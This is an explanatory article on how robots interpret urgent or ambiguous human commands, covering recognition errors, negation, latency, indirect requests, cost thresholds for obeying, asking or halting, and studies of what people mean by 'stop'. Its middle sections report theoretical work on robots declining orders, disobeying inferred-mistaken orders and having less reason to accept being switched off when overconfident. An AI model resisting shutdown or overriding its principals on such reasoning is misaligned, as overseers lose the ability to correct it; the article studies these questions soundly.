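# How robots interpret ambiguous and urgent human commands, spoken and gestured

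## How a person's signal becomes a robot's action

Robots that work near people take instructions through speech and through gestures such as pointing or raising a palm. Command interpretation turns these signals into movement, using speech recognition, computer vision, language modelling and motion control. The instructions are often incomplete, especially when something is going wrong and people don't have time for a full sentence.

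The subject raises three questions: why robots misread commands that people give under stress, which of several things people mean by a stop signal, and how designers can make a robot's response predictable to the person shouting or gesturing. No single kind of evidence answers all three. Researchers can use theoretical models to derive when a robot should obey, ask or halt, but the results depend on the models' assumptions. Experiments measure how often a particular step fails under conditions the experimenters chose. Field reports describe what deployed robots did when something went wrong, but they rarely record how many days passed without incident.

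A robot arm is carrying a pan across a kitchen when a person raises a palm and shouts "Stop, not there!" To respond, the robot has to detect the signal, transcribe the words and classify the gesture, decide whether the person was addressing it, link "there" to a place, infer what the person wants, choose an action, and carry it out. Each step uses the output of the one before, including any mistakes.

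### Separate modules or one model

The older design gives each job to its own program. Sangchai, Boonpun and colleagues (2025), in *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots*, built a robot arm this way. A speech module transcribes what the user says, and vision modules outline objects, name them and work out their positions. A language model turns the request into subtasks, a second layer translates those into calls to the robot's functions, and a motion controller computes a collision-free path. An engineer can read what passed between any two modules, but modular systems mostly handle predefined tasks and need a lot of engineering for new ones, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which reports experiments on a similar arm.

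Sangchai and colleagues also let one word bypass the planner. When the recogniser detects "STOP", the arm halts until the user says "OKAY". All other speech reaches the planner only if it ends in the word "execute", though an earlier version waited for three seconds of silence instead. On that description, "Stop, not there!" would halt the pan, but "not there" would never reach the planner, and "OKAY" might well send the pan on to the same spot. They call the halt an emergency stop, but it depends on software recognising a word, unlike the dedicated stop buttons on industrial machines.

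The newer design combines most of the chain in one network. It builds on a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. Given a photograph of the kitchen and a question about what is on the hob, such a model might output "a pan". A vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotics* (Kawaharazuka, Oh and colleagues, 2025) restricts the term to models that generate the control commands themselves, which excludes systems that choose from a menu of ready-made skills. Typically a vision-language model forms the backbone, and a second component, the action expert or action head, converts its internal representation into motor commands. The boundary between the older and newer designs is not sharp. For example, the survey *Weights or Skills?* (2026) describes GR00T N1, a model for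 humanoid robots that pairs a slow reasoning network with a fast one for movement.

These models usually receive the instruction as text, so detection and transcription happen outside them. They can work out the addressee, place, goal and action internally, without producing readable output between steps. When such a robot puts the pan in the wrong place, it is hard to tell which step failed.

### From a shout to a line of text

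Microphones pick up the shout together with the extractor fan, the arm's motors and anyone else who is talking. *Human-robot conversation with multiple participants in noisy public spaces* (2026) describes the usual hands-free equipment as a microphone array plus a technique for extracting the current speaker's voice. If the speech detector starts a moment late and cuts off the first word, the recogniser receives only "not there". The robot can then get the command to stop only from the raised palm, if the camera has it in view.

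Speech recognition turns the recorded sound into text. A typical pipeline reduces the sound to numerical features, scores how well they match different speech sounds and how likely different word sequences are, and outputs the best candidate. Engineers grade the result by word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words spoken. This measure doesn't account for how much an error changes the meaning. If the command is "Stop, not there", writing "their" for "there" and dropping "not" both give an error rate of one in three. The first error is probably harmless, but the second sends "Stop there" to the next step, which names the forbidden place as the place to stop. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, found the same problem at a smaller scale in Korean, where one wrong character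 can change the meaning of a question.

Researchers can measure how much transcription errors affect the action a system chooses. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2026) fed smart-home commands to a recogniser and passed its text to a language model that had to return the right action, object and location. The larger of their two language models got every command right when given correct transcripts. With the recogniser's text, its accuracy was 98.3% for clean recordings and 60.2% when background babble was as loud as the speaker. In one case, the recogniser transcribed "Heat down" as "Feet down", and the system returned an instruction to deactivate the feet.

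Transcripts can also lose punctuation and tone, as *Enhancing Speech Large Language Models through Reinforced Behavior Alignment* (2025) points out, and a shout transcribed without its exclamation mark looks like a remark. One response is to feed sound directly into a language model. In the test by Choi and colleagues this helped a little (65.8% against 60.2% in the loudest babble), though the direct model sometimes caught the general meaning but got a detail wrong, returning "rock" for "rap". *From Sound to Sense* (2026) found transcripts more effective for locating a spoken-about place in a satellite image, but only with a good recogniser. A text model scored 80.8 with a recogniser trained for the domain and 53.0 with a weak one, against 72.0 for the best direct system. The quality of the recogniser therefore seems to matter at least as much as whether the system uses a transcript, though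 neither experiment tested shouting.

The robot interprets the palm through a parallel process. *GIVE* (2026), a method for adding gestures to vision-language-action models, first estimates the positions of the hand's joints and uses them to distinguish, for instance, a pointing hand from a receiving one. A raised palm and a hand held out to take something have similar shapes. If the classifier mistakes the raised palm for a receiving hand, the later steps treat it as a request to hand over a hot pan.

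### Who is meant, and where "there" is

By requiring a wake word, voice assistants mostly avoid having to work out whom a speaker is addressing. A frightened person is unlikely to say one, so a robot in a room with several people needs other cues, the obvious one being where the speaker faces. Al-Ratrout, Sharmin and Barmaki (2026), in *Who Is Talking to the Agent?*, tested how language models use this cue in 40 synthetic conversations between two people and an AI agent in a virtual room. Some sentences could have been meant for either listener. When the speaker faced the intended listener, including the facing direction raised one model's accuracy from 56% to 99.5%. When the speaker faced the other listener, including it cut accuracy from 55% to 9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. The model had relied on facing direction instead of weighing it against other cues.

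That study involved no robots or emergencies, but the same pattern could be a problem in the kitchen. Someone who shouts about a pan is probably looking at the pan or at the child beside it. If the software classifies the shout as meant for the child, it passes nothing on, resulting in a missed stop, in which the robot carries on although a person signalled it to stop.

If the signal gets through, the robot has to work out where "there" is. People usually clarify such words by pointing, as *DeicticVLA* (2026) observes, so *GIVE* extends a line from the index finger into the scene and draws it on the camera image. Even deliberate pointing is hard to interpret. *Beyond Language* (2026) collected over 15,000 examples of pointing seen from a first-person viewpoint, and its own method located the target acceptably in about 64% of cases on one task, using still images and clear index-finger pointing.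 A raised palm is harder to interpret because it doesn't point at anything. "There" could be the lit burner at the end of the arm's path or the counter the pan is passing over. If the software picks the counter, the next step receives an instruction to keep off the counter, and the burner remains an acceptable destination.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and uncertainty

The word "there" is ambiguous, but robotics papers use the term "ambiguity" loosely. Sun, Weber and colleagues (2026) try to clarify it in *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Ambiguity in Human-Robot Interaction*.

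- **Ambiguity**: a command has two or more distinct meanings. "Pick up the apple on the table" is ambiguous when there are several apples.
- **Vagueness**: a command has one meaning with no sharp boundary. In "clean this table thoroughly", nothing fixes where thorough begins.
- **Uncertainty**: the robot lacks knowledge about the world. Told to pick up the toy car from under the table, a robot that cannot see the car does not know whether it is there.

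Ambiguity and vagueness often occur together. In a room with several tables, "Move closer to the table" is ambiguous about which table and vague about how close.

Separating them matters because a remedy for one does little for the others. The robot looking for the toy car should move and look again, as Sun and colleagues propose. Looking again does not help with the apples, since the robot can already see all of them. It needs something that picks one out, such as a pointing finger, the earlier conversation or a question. "Thoroughly" has no right answer that the robot could find by looking or by asking "which one?", so somebody has to set a standard, either in advance or by saying when to stop. In the kitchen, three words raise all three problems: the robot has to work out which surface is "there", how far away counts as "not there", and whether the burner hidden behind the pan is lit.

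Sun and colleagues' scheme is conceptual and comes without an experiment, and its categories overlap somewhat (they class some vagueness as uncertainty). It still helps in interpreting results from other papers. *AmbiK* (2025), a dataset of kitchen instructions, defines an instruction as ambiguous if some step of the plan leaves several possible choices and a wrong one may have undesirable consequences. This definition covers how slowly to pour a sauce, which Sun and colleagues' scheme would class as vagueness. *3D Instruction Ambiguity Detection* (2026) likewise counts "the large chair" as ambiguous because "large" has no fixed limit. A score for "detecting ambiguity" may therefore combine problems that need different treatment.

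### From goal to movement

Even when the software has identified the right words and the right burner, it still has to work out what the person wants. The robot described in *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) uses a language model to classify each utterance as a request, an error report, a reply, a reaction to an error, or irrelevant. "Stop, not there!" is both a request and an error report, and it rules out one destination without naming another.

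Robots handle the word "not" poorly. Li, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, tested π0.5, Physical Intelligence's vision-language-action model, after further training on positive instructions only. In simulation, it succeeded on 92.8% of positive instructions and 2.6% of those containing an exclusion. When the exclusion concerned a destination ("pick up the tomato but do not place it into the box"), the figures were 96% and 0%. On a real arm, it completed 229 of 250 positive trials and 31 of 250 negated ones. It failed all 50 times when told to put a bowl other than the stainless-steel one in the microwave.

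Part of the explanation is that the words act mainly by changing which parts of the picture stand out, and naming a burner to forbid it can still make it stand out. When Li and colleagues blocked the network's internal connections between instruction and action, the movements barely changed, but when they blocked those between instruction and image, the model could no longer tell the permitted object from the forbidden one. Using a separate vision-language model to rewrite each instruction in positive terms brought success on negated instructions to only 55.7%. It dropped the exception from "place any food except the chips on the plate", leaving "place any food on the plate".

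Added training greatly raised success, to about 88% in simulation and 222 of 250 on the real arm. But the real-arm test used the same five exclusions as the added training, so it provides little evidence of how the arm would handle a new one. All the instructions also came before the movement began. In the kitchen, the equivalent error would leave "put the pan there" as the goal, and the planner would not change course.

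A robot can have the right goal and still take the wrong action. According to the review *Voice Agents* (2026), clarification is useful only if its result reaches the plan that depends on it. A plan that exists only in software is easy to rewrite, but once the robot has sent a command to its motors, it may need to cancel the command or undo the first action with a second. The typical error is to update the plan but leave the old command running, so the screen shows the new destination while the robot keeps moving the pan toward the old one. The review found little direct evidence on the whole sequence, from spoken correction to new plan to cancelled movement.

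The last step is the movement itself, where the problem is delay. A vision-language-action model usually outputs an action chunk, a short run of future movements computed together. *Understanding Asynchronous Inference Methods for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) explains that chunks limit the build-up of small errors and spread the computing time, tens to hundreds of milliseconds, over several movements. Many robots carry out one chunk while computing the next, so they act on old information. According to *Leave No Observation Behind* (2025), that information can be as old as the computing delay plus the time the robot spends on one chunk before switching to the next. With a delay of 100 ms and five actions of 50 ms each, the total is 350 ms. A new instruction enters the model together with a new image, so a shout that just misses one computation would wait about as long, while the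 arm keeps moving. Li and colleagues measured roughly 480 ms per computation on their arm, so the computing delay can be well above 100 ms.

In *VLALagBench*, Wen, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how such delays affect success when the target moves. In simulation, with objects travelling at 10 cm per second, a 100 ms delay cut the success rate from 71.5% to 40.5% on one task and from 86.5% to 74.0% on a more forgiving one. They varied how the objects moved but never changed the instruction partway through, so applying their results to a late "stop" is an extrapolation.

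A wrong movement then becomes the starting point for the next one. In the field study *Signal or 'Noise'* (2026), a robot making coffee dropped the capsule on the floor, still made the movements for loading it, closed the machine and brewed a cup of hot water. The person watching reacted again to about 64% of errors carried forward like this, which gave the robot another signal to detect.

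## Theory: when a robot should obey, ask or halt

A robot that transcribes every word correctly must still work out whether the words were an order, and then whether to obey, ask a question or halt. Research on recognising orders draws mostly on linguistics, while research on whether to follow them draws on decision theory and game theory.

### Requests that don't sound like requests

If someone says "That's hot!" as a robot arm swings a hot pan past a child, the words only describe temperature, but the speaker almost certainly wants the robot to stop or move the pan away. Linguists call this an indirect speech act, an utterance whose intended meaning differs from its literal one. "Can you open the door?" is usually an indirect request, but a caregiver who asks a disabled person this may want to know whether they can, as Sarathy, Tsuetaki and colleagues point out in *Reasoning Requirements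 for Indirect Speech Act Interpretation*.

People also speak indirectly to robots. In *Thank You for Sharing that Interesting Fact!* (Williams, Thames and colleagues, 2018), 49 people either ordered from a robot waiter or directed a robot to knock over towers of cans. A hidden person operated the robot, which participants believed was autonomous (a Wizard-of-Oz study). Of 295 utterances about the task, 52% were indirect. The typical share was 75% in the restaurant and 16% in the demolition task, which has no familiar etiquette. For about half the participants, the robot took everything literally and answered "Could you..." by confirming that it was able to. These people needed a median of six utterances to place three orders, compared with four for the others. One failed about ten times to order water before succeeding with "My order is water".

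The low figure for indirect commands in the demolition task doesn't show that people in danger give direct orders, because nobody in the study was in a hurry. An emergency probably resembles the demolition task more than the restaurant, since a frightened person has little reason to be polite. But people may also be indirect to save time, because shouting "That's hot!" is quicker than saying what to do about the danger.

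*A Hybrid Architectural Approach to Understanding and Appropriately Generating Indirect Speech Acts* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2013) combines two ways for a robot to work out what a speaker means. For stock phrases, the robot applies a rule that links the wording, in a given context, to what the speaker wants. For anything else, it reasons about plans. If it asks where the mailroom is and the person answers "Follow me", it searches its possible plans for reaching the mailroom, finds one that involves following somebody, and switches to it. If no plan contains what the person did, it concludes that the person has probably misunderstood its goal and may explain what it is trying to do.

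The plan search was designed to handle answers to the robot's own questions, so it assumes the person is helping the plan along. Someone who shouts a warning is trying to interrupt the plan. If a person shouts "That's hot!" while the robot is carrying a pan to a burner, the warning matches no step in the plan, so the robot could explain where it is taking the pan while continuing to move it. A designer would have to add rules for interruptions.

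Briggs, Williams and Scheutz (2017) later introduced mechanisms that handled every indirect form in their own experiments, along with other common ones. Sarathy and colleagues object that rule-based systems of this kind generally don't reason over several aspects of context at once. In their approach, the robot checks that the speaker intends the action and believes the robot is able, willing and obliged to do it before treating a question as a request. "Can you stop?", shouted at a moving arm, is easy to classify as a request because the speaker presumably believes that the arm can stop. In over 15,000 utterances from three collections of task dialogue, Sarathy and colleagues found only 20 pairs in which nearly identical words were a request in one place and a question in the other. This kind of ambiguity may be rare, at least when people are working together calmly.

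Tone of voice helps only a little in telling whether a sentence is a request. In the experiment reported in *The Role of Prosody in Disambiguating English Indirect Requests*, listeners judged whether sentences like "My office is really hot" were requests. They were right only 55% of the time, though this was better than chance. The experiment covered ordinary requests, not shouts, which may be easier to interpret.

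The robot therefore often has only a degree of belief about what the speaker wants. *DS Theoretic Learning of ISA Comprehension Norms* expresses this as a rule, u ∧ C ⇒[α,β] i, meaning that utterance u in context C implies intention i with a strength between α and β. Both numbers lie between 0 and 1, and a wide gap means the robot has little evidence either way. If someone says "That's hot!" while a pan moves toward a child, the interval for "the speaker wants me to stop" might be 0.4 to 0.9. The robot can also ask for clarification, and Williams, Briggs and colleagues proposed mechanisms for generating such requests.

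### When a robot may decline

A robot that recognises a request doesn't have to carry it out. *Sorry, I Can't Do That* (Briggs and Scheutz, 2015) lists five conditions for accepting a directive: the robot must know how to do the task, be physically able to do it, be free to do it now, have a social role that obliges it to, and break no norm by doing it. In the paper's logic, the robot adopts a goal if it is obliged to and no rule permits it to refuse. The paper's example is a rule that lets the robot refuse any action that could harm someone, including the robot itself.

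Briggs and Scheutz demonstrated this with a Nao, a small humanoid robot, standing at the edge of a raised surface. When a person told it to walk forward, it detected by sonar that nothing would support it, so it refused and explained why. The person then said "I will catch you". The robot accepted this as an exception to the safety rule and walked forward when told again. This was a proof of concept, and part of the code for explaining refusals was hand-written for particular cases.

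People do respond to refusals. Briggs, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Why and How Robots Should Say 'No'*, review experiments in which a Nao protested against knocking down a tower that it had apparently just built. The robot would have complied after three repeated requests, but between a third and a half of the participants ended the task before then. This could be harmful if the robot is wrong, because someone might withdraw a correct order.

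These conditions don't suit stop commands well. The 2021 review defends the social-role condition with the example of a robot that follows a random person down the street because that person asked it to. But a stranger may be the only one who has seen the child, so a designer would need to add an obligation to obey anyone who shouts "stop". The safety rule is harder to fix. If a robot is holding up a patient, either halting or carrying on could harm the patient, and a rule that permits refusal over any possible harm doesn't determine which is worse.

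Asking a question can also mislead people about what a robot is willing to do. If someone orders a robot to throw "the cup" at a person and it asks which cup, it implies that it would throw one of them. Jackson and Williams, in *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, warn of this problem in robots that ask automatically. In their design, the robot checks every reading of the order against its moral rules before it responds.

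### Comparing the costs

Weighing one harm against another requires numbers, and those used here are invented. Let p be the probability that a shout is a real stop command, meaning that somebody wants this robot to stop.

| Response | Cost if the stop is real | Cost if it isn't | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | 100 | 0 | 100p |
| Ask | 40 (the delay) | 0.3 | 40p + 0.3(1 − p) |
| Halt | 0 | 1 | 1 − p |

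Continuing and asking have the same expected loss when 100p = 40p + 0.3(1 − p), which gives p = 0.3/60.3, or about 0.5%. Asking and halting have the same expected loss at p = 0.7/40.7, or about 1.7%. The robot should continue below 0.5%, ask between the two values and halt above 1.7%. At p = 10%, the expected loss is 10 for continuing, 4.27 for asking and 0.9 for halting. Halting is clearly best, even though nine out of ten such halts would be false stops, which nobody wanted.

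Suppose instead that the robot is supporting a patient who is getting out of bed, and a needless halt has a cost of 50 rather than 1. The boundary between asking and halting moves to p = 49.7/89.7, so asking is best from about 0.5% to 55%. At p = 10%, the expected cost is now 45 for halting and still 4.27 for asking. "When in doubt, halt" is good advice only where halting does little harm, which isn't true of a self-driving vehicle that stops in front of an ambulance. The whole interval for "That's hot!", from 40% to 90%, lies above the 1.7% needed to halt with a pan, but it includes the 55% needed to halt with a patient.

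The patient example still makes halting look better than it should, because it assumes that halting does no harm when somebody did want the robot to stop. If freezing under the patient's weight carried a penalty of 30 even then, asking would be best up to about 83%. The penalty depends on what the robot does when it halts. Engineers call the condition a robot should reach when told to stop a safe state, and it doesn't always mean standing still or cutting power. Here it might mean lowering the patient back onto the bed, and if the robot can do that safely, the penalty for stopping becomes small again.

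Asking is useful only if there is time for an answer. In the pan example, if the penalty for delay were more than 70 instead of 40, asking would never be the best choice, and the robot should switch from continuing to halting at about 1%. If the robot could reduce the penalty to 10 by slowing down while it asked, asking would be best from about 0.3% to 6.5%.

The robot also needs to estimate p, which it can do by combining several signals. Say one shout in 500 near the robot is a stop meant for it, so p starts at 0.2% and the robot continues. If a raised palm is ten times as common with real stops as with other shouts, seeing one raises p to about 2%, and the robot halts without passing through the range in which asking is best. Designers can also set the threshold for asking from statistics on recorded errors, instead of from estimates of how bad each outcome would be.

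### The off-switch game

In the cost example, a real stop is correct by definition, but people sometimes stop things they would have been better off leaving alone. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) ask when a robot trying to serve a person should let that person overrule it.

In the model, the robot is considering an action worth U to the person. Being switched off is worth 0, so U measures how much better or worse acting is than being off. The person knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait for the person to either let it proceed or switch it off.

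Suppose that moving the pan as planned is worth +10 with probability 80% and −30 with probability 20% (invented numbers again). Acting at once is worth 8 − 6 = 2 on average. A rational person permits the good plan and vetoes the bad one, so waiting is worth 8 on average. The difference of 6 is the expected harm the veto prevents. A robot that was certain about U would gain nothing from waiting, because it would learn nothing from the person's choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, with a rational person, waiting is never worse than the alternatives and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

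This result is weaker when the person makes mistakes. If the person chooses wrongly in a fraction e of cases, whether the plan is good or bad, waiting is worth 8(1 − e) − 6e, which is better than acting at once as long as e is below about 43%. If the robot is 99% sure that its plan is good, waiting is better only if e is below about 3%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. It would be irresponsible to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the toddler's judgement is poor.

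When the robot's belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², they derive the advantage of waiting as

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · Pr(C).

Here π(U) is the probability that the person permits an action worth U, π′ is its slope, E is the average over the robot's belief, and C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large when the robot is unsure and the person permits better actions more often. The second term is the expected loss if the person overruled the robot at random. The robot should wait when Δ is positive.

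In the simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had, so designers can't solve the problem by making it as unsure as possible. The loss from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions the robot could choose from. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same balance. A robot that is too certain, and knows the person to be irrational, has less reason to let itself be switched off, while one that is too uncertain defers so much that it is of little use.

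The game simplifies two things that matter for a shouted stop. Waiting carries no penalty in the game, whereas the arm in the kitchen is already moving. The robot in the game also never mishears the person's answer. A misheard answer has the same effect as a mistaken person, because both raise e. A confident robot with a poor microphone would then have less reason to defer, even though the person's judgement is no worse. This is an argument for an emergency stop button, which halts a machine without interpreting what the person meant.

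### Following the order or the wish behind it

The off-switch game is played once, but Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives a series of orders and can learn from them. The value of an action is a weighted sum of its features, which in the kitchen might include speed and distance from the child. The person knows the weights, and the robot estimates them from past orders. A blindly obedient robot always follows the order, while an inferring robot takes the action with the highest estimated value.

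The person in the model is noisily rational, meaning they are more likely to order better actions but sometimes make mistakes. They order an action with probability proportional to exp(value/β). When β is near zero, they almost always give the best order, and when β is very large, their orders are nearly random.

A robot that has a correct model of the person and makes the best use of the evidence does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it does better unless the person always gives the best order. For example, it can treat one bad order as a mistake when twenty earlier orders suggest the person wants something else. To do better, the robot must sometimes disobey, and with enough evidence it follows an order only when that order is the best one. A more error-prone person leaves more room for improvement, but the robot learns more slowly because each order carries less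 information.

This result can reverse if the robot's model is wrong. In simulations by Milli and colleagues, a robot whose model lacked relevant features disobeyed more than it should have and could do worse than a blindly obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features did much less harm. The robot became more obedient and still outperformed the blindly obedient one.

A missing feature can make an inferring robot disobey a good order. For example, the robot might rate burners only on speed and steadiness. The front burner is best on both, the back one worst on both, and the middle one in between, so no weighting of the two makes the middle burner the best choice. A person might still order the pan onto the middle burner because the child can reach the front one and the back one is too hot. The inferring robot will not obey, however often the person repeats the order, while a blindly obedient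 robot would correctly put the pan there.

A robot's choices also depend on how it estimates the weights. A maximum-likelihood robot picks the weights that make the past orders most probable. Being wrong about β doesn't change its choices, but it can change those of the theoretically optimal robot, which also uses prior beliefs about the weights. If the size of the weights is limited, the maximum-likelihood robot also follows a person's first order whenever some weighting would make that order best.

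Milli and colleagues use this last property to detect a bad model. The robot always obeys the first ten orders. For each one, it checks whether an estimate based on that order alone would have led to the same action. If the actions often differ, the model is probably missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In simulation, this check improved results when features were missing and did no lasting damage when none were.

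Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience until their models are better. That is sensible for a stop command, but it assumes the robot heard the order correctly, including the "not" in "not there". The ten-order check is also hard to apply to emergencies, because a robot might work for months before its first one and know the person only from routine orders. In the simplified model behind most of these results, each situation is independent of the last, so the model leaves out lasting consequences, such as those of dropping a pan.

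### Fractions of a second and frightened people

A robot would have to make these comparisons before the arm reaches the burner, and computing delays already use up part of that time, so it can't wait until then to work out how much harm each response would do. Most of that harm depends on the task and not on the shout, so a designer can set thresholds in advance, such as 1.7% for halting with a pan and 55% for halting with a patient. The robot then only has to estimate p in the moment. The arm that Sangchai and colleagues built halts whenever it detects "STOP". In effect, it uses one very low threshold for every task, which is reasonable if halting never does much harm.

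Estimating p accurately is hard because real stops are rare, which gives the robot few examples to learn from. Errors in the estimate again matter more when halting does more harm. In the pan example at p = 1%, all three responses have an expected loss between 0.7 and 1, so a poor choice does little damage. But if a robot supporting a patient estimates p at 60% when it is really 10%, it halts with an expected loss of 45, when asking would have had an expected loss of 4.27.

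The assumption about human error is more doubtful. In the off-switch game, a noisily rational person permits an action worth U with probability 1/(1 + exp(−U/β)). With β = 5, the person wrongly permits an action worth −1 about 45% of the time, but one worth −30 only about once in 400. Mistakes therefore become rarer in the model as the stakes rise, but stress could well have the opposite effect on real people, since the most dangerous moments often leave the least time to think. Milli and colleagues acknowledge that people are not truly noisily rational, and neither they nor Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested their models on people.

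It also matters which way people err, and a single β cannot describe both a person who freezes and one who panics. In the earlier example with the 80% plan, if the person freezes and never vetoes anything, waiting is worth exactly as much as acting at once, apart from the lost time. If the person panics and vetoes good plans along with bad ones, waiting is worse than acting only if they reject more than 75% of the good ones. For the robot that is 99% sure of its plan, that limit falls to about 3%.

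Some errors people make under stress may not be random. Someone who confuses left and right may shout "left" three times while meaning right. A robot that assumes errors are independent would treat each repetition as further evidence for going left.

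## Studies of people: what they mean by "stop" and how they direct robots

People use "stop" more loosely than it is used in the off-switch game, where it is a veto that the robot either respects or doesn't. In *Making Sense of Stop*, Claire Bonial, Taylor Hudson, Stephanie Lukin, Anthony Baker and David Traum (2022) studied 132 cases in which someone said "stop" to a robot and tried to work out what each speaker wanted.

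### Five meanings of one word

In its simplest sense, "stop" is the opposite of "go" and means to end movement at some place or time, as in "stop at the sink". It can also mean pause. A driver at a stop sign waits for the road to clear and then carries on, and someone who needs a moment to lift a child out of the way might want a robot carrying a pan to do the same.

A third sense ends whatever the listener is doing, whether or not it involves moving, so a person can tell a robot to stop stirring. (Bonial and colleagues point out that even "stop stopping" makes sense.) A fourth forbids something in future, as in "stop interrupting me". The fifth means roughly "you misunderstood me". The speaker has noticed that an instruction is going wrong and uses "stop" to begin a repair, which is an attempt to correct an instruction that was misunderstood or badly given. Linguists call words used this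 way edit markers. Other examples are "no" and "uh" in "go west, no, uh, go east".

If someone shouts "stop" while the robot is moving a pan, most of these meanings call for the same immediate response but differ in what the robot should do next. After a pause, it should continue to the same burner. If the person wanted to end the task, it should put the pan somewhere safe and wait. A ban on using that burner should still apply at the next meal, and perhaps longer. After a repair, the robot should expect a new instruction, which may make sense only in light of the old one.

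### What 132 stops meant

The recordings come from SCOUT, a collection of 278 dialogues from a Wizard-of-Oz study. An operator at a remote workstation spoke to a small wheeled robot to search a dim, unfamiliar building for things like doorways or signs that someone had recently been there. The operator had a floor map that grew as the robot moved, text replies from the robot, and still photographs on request. Two hidden people controlled the robot. One listened to the operator, asked about unclear instructions, and passed simplified versions to the other, who drove the robot with a joystick.

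Bonial and colleagues searched 208 twenty-minute trials, so the 132 uses average about two per hour. They sorted each use by when the operator said it and whether the surrounding conversation showed any evidence of a repair.

| When the operator said "stop" | No evidence of repair | Evidence of repair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the original instruction | 38 | 0 | 38 |
| While answering the robot's question | 2 | 7 | 9 |
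| After the robot accepted, before it moved | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| During the movement | 59 | 12 | 71 |
| After the movement had ended | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| **Total** | **113** | **19** | **132** |

The first two rows contain 47 uses of "stop", more than a third of the total, in which the person was not asking the robot to halt at that moment. Some specified where to stop ("Move forward to end of hallway, stop at wall"), and others separated the steps of a longer instruction. In the seven repairs in the second row, people supplied missing information when the robot asked how far to go, with answers such as "until I tell you to stop".

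These uses would cause trouble for Sangchai and colleagues' arm, which halts at the word "stop" itself. If told "Bring the pan over and stop at the sink", the arm would halt before it started moving. This false stop would do little harm, but the arm wouldn't carry out the instruction.

Of the 71 stops during movement, 59 gave no sign that anything had gone wrong. For example, one operator told the robot to turn in a full circle and take a photo every 45 degrees, saw a red bucket in one of the photos, said "Stop", and then sent the robot toward the bucket. The robot had done as asked, but the operator now wanted it to do something else. The other 12 stops, about one in six, began a repair, an exchange to fix a problem.

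That figure of 12 is uncertain, and Bonial and colleagues call all their counts rough. They could not ask the operators what they had meant, so they assumed an ordinary halt unless the conversation suggested otherwise. The figure is more likely to be too low than too high, because the conversation would not reveal a misunderstanding if the operator gave up and asked for something else. But they may also have counted some stops that were not repairs. One operator, looking for shovels, ordered the robot forward ten feet, said "stop", and asked whether it could see any shovels. Bonial and colleagues counted this as a repair, partly because the operator had hesitated and the robot had moved only nine feet, but they acknowledged that it could have been a change of plan.

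All 12 of these repairs came while the robot was moving. This fits psychologist Willem Levelt's older finding about human conversation that speakers tend to correct a slip of the tongue at once but notice unsuitable wording later, often from the listener's reaction. SCOUT operators who caught their own slips said "no" or "uh", never "stop". A robot's reaction is often the movement itself, so the person discovers the misunderstanding by watching the robot do the wrong thing.

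### What should follow the halt

In another of the SCOUT dialogues, an operator told the robot to go straight and, when it asked how far, said five feet. Partway through, the operator said "okay stop". The robot reported that it had been able to move only about four feet, and the next instruction was "go east, go east five feet".

The robot was right to halt here, as it was with the red bucket, but the two cases need different handling afterwards. If the robot had treated this "stop" as a pause, it would have tried to finish the last foot straight ahead. Ending the task and erasing the old instruction would have worked, but only because the operator repeated the distance. If the operator had said only "east", the robot would have needed the "five feet" from the erased instruction. With the red bucket, however, keeping parts of the old instruction would be a mistake, because the robot might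 go on taking unwanted photographs.

A robot can't tell these cases apart from the word "stop", and only sometimes can from the next sentence. Seven of the 12 repairs during movement were changes, which reuse part of the original instruction, as "five feet" does here. The other five were fresh starts, which reuse none of it and so look much like a new plan. Bonial and colleagues recommend that after any "stop" during movement, the robot compare the next instruction with the interrupted one and, where useful, combine information from both. In SCOUT, this comparison could have picked out the seven changes but probably not the five fresh starts. They proposed it as future work and had not yet tried it on a robot.

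They also suggest that the robot can ignore a "stop" that arrives just as it finishes, or one that names a place where it would stop anyway. That is reasonable for the SCOUT robot, which comes to rest by default, though they mention that a robot that rolls like a ball might not. The suggestion also relies on the robot correctly judging that it has finished. A robot that wrongly believes its arm is at rest would ignore a real stop command, while halting a robot that has already halted does no harm, so ignoring the word seems to gain little.

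*Multifloor Dialogue Structure* (Traum, 2022), a lecture based partly on the same work, lists seven possible responses to "stop", from braking to asking for clarification. A robot that can halt safely can do so before it works out which response is right, then use whatever the person says next to decide whether to resume, revise or drop the task.

All of this evidence comes from people who were in no danger. The robot was slow, and instructions took from about five seconds to a minute to carry out. In an example from Traum's lecture, "robot stop" took about eight seconds to get from the operator to the person with the joystick. Lukin, Gervits and colleagues (2018), in *ScoutBot*, explain that the connection was too limited and unreliable for the robot to set off and wait to be told when to stop, because it might go too far. The hidden assistant therefore kept asking for distances. The arrangement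 discouraged operators from starting the robot and saying "stop" when it had gone far enough, which may be the most natural way to use the word with a nearby robot. Answers like "until I tell you to stop" suggest that some operators wanted to do this.

In a kitchen, a larger share of stops would probably mean "this is wrong". Someone watching a robot arm swing toward a child is unlikely to say "stop" because they have spotted an interesting object. The SCOUT figures don't show how much larger that share would be.

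### Left, right and a robot that faces you

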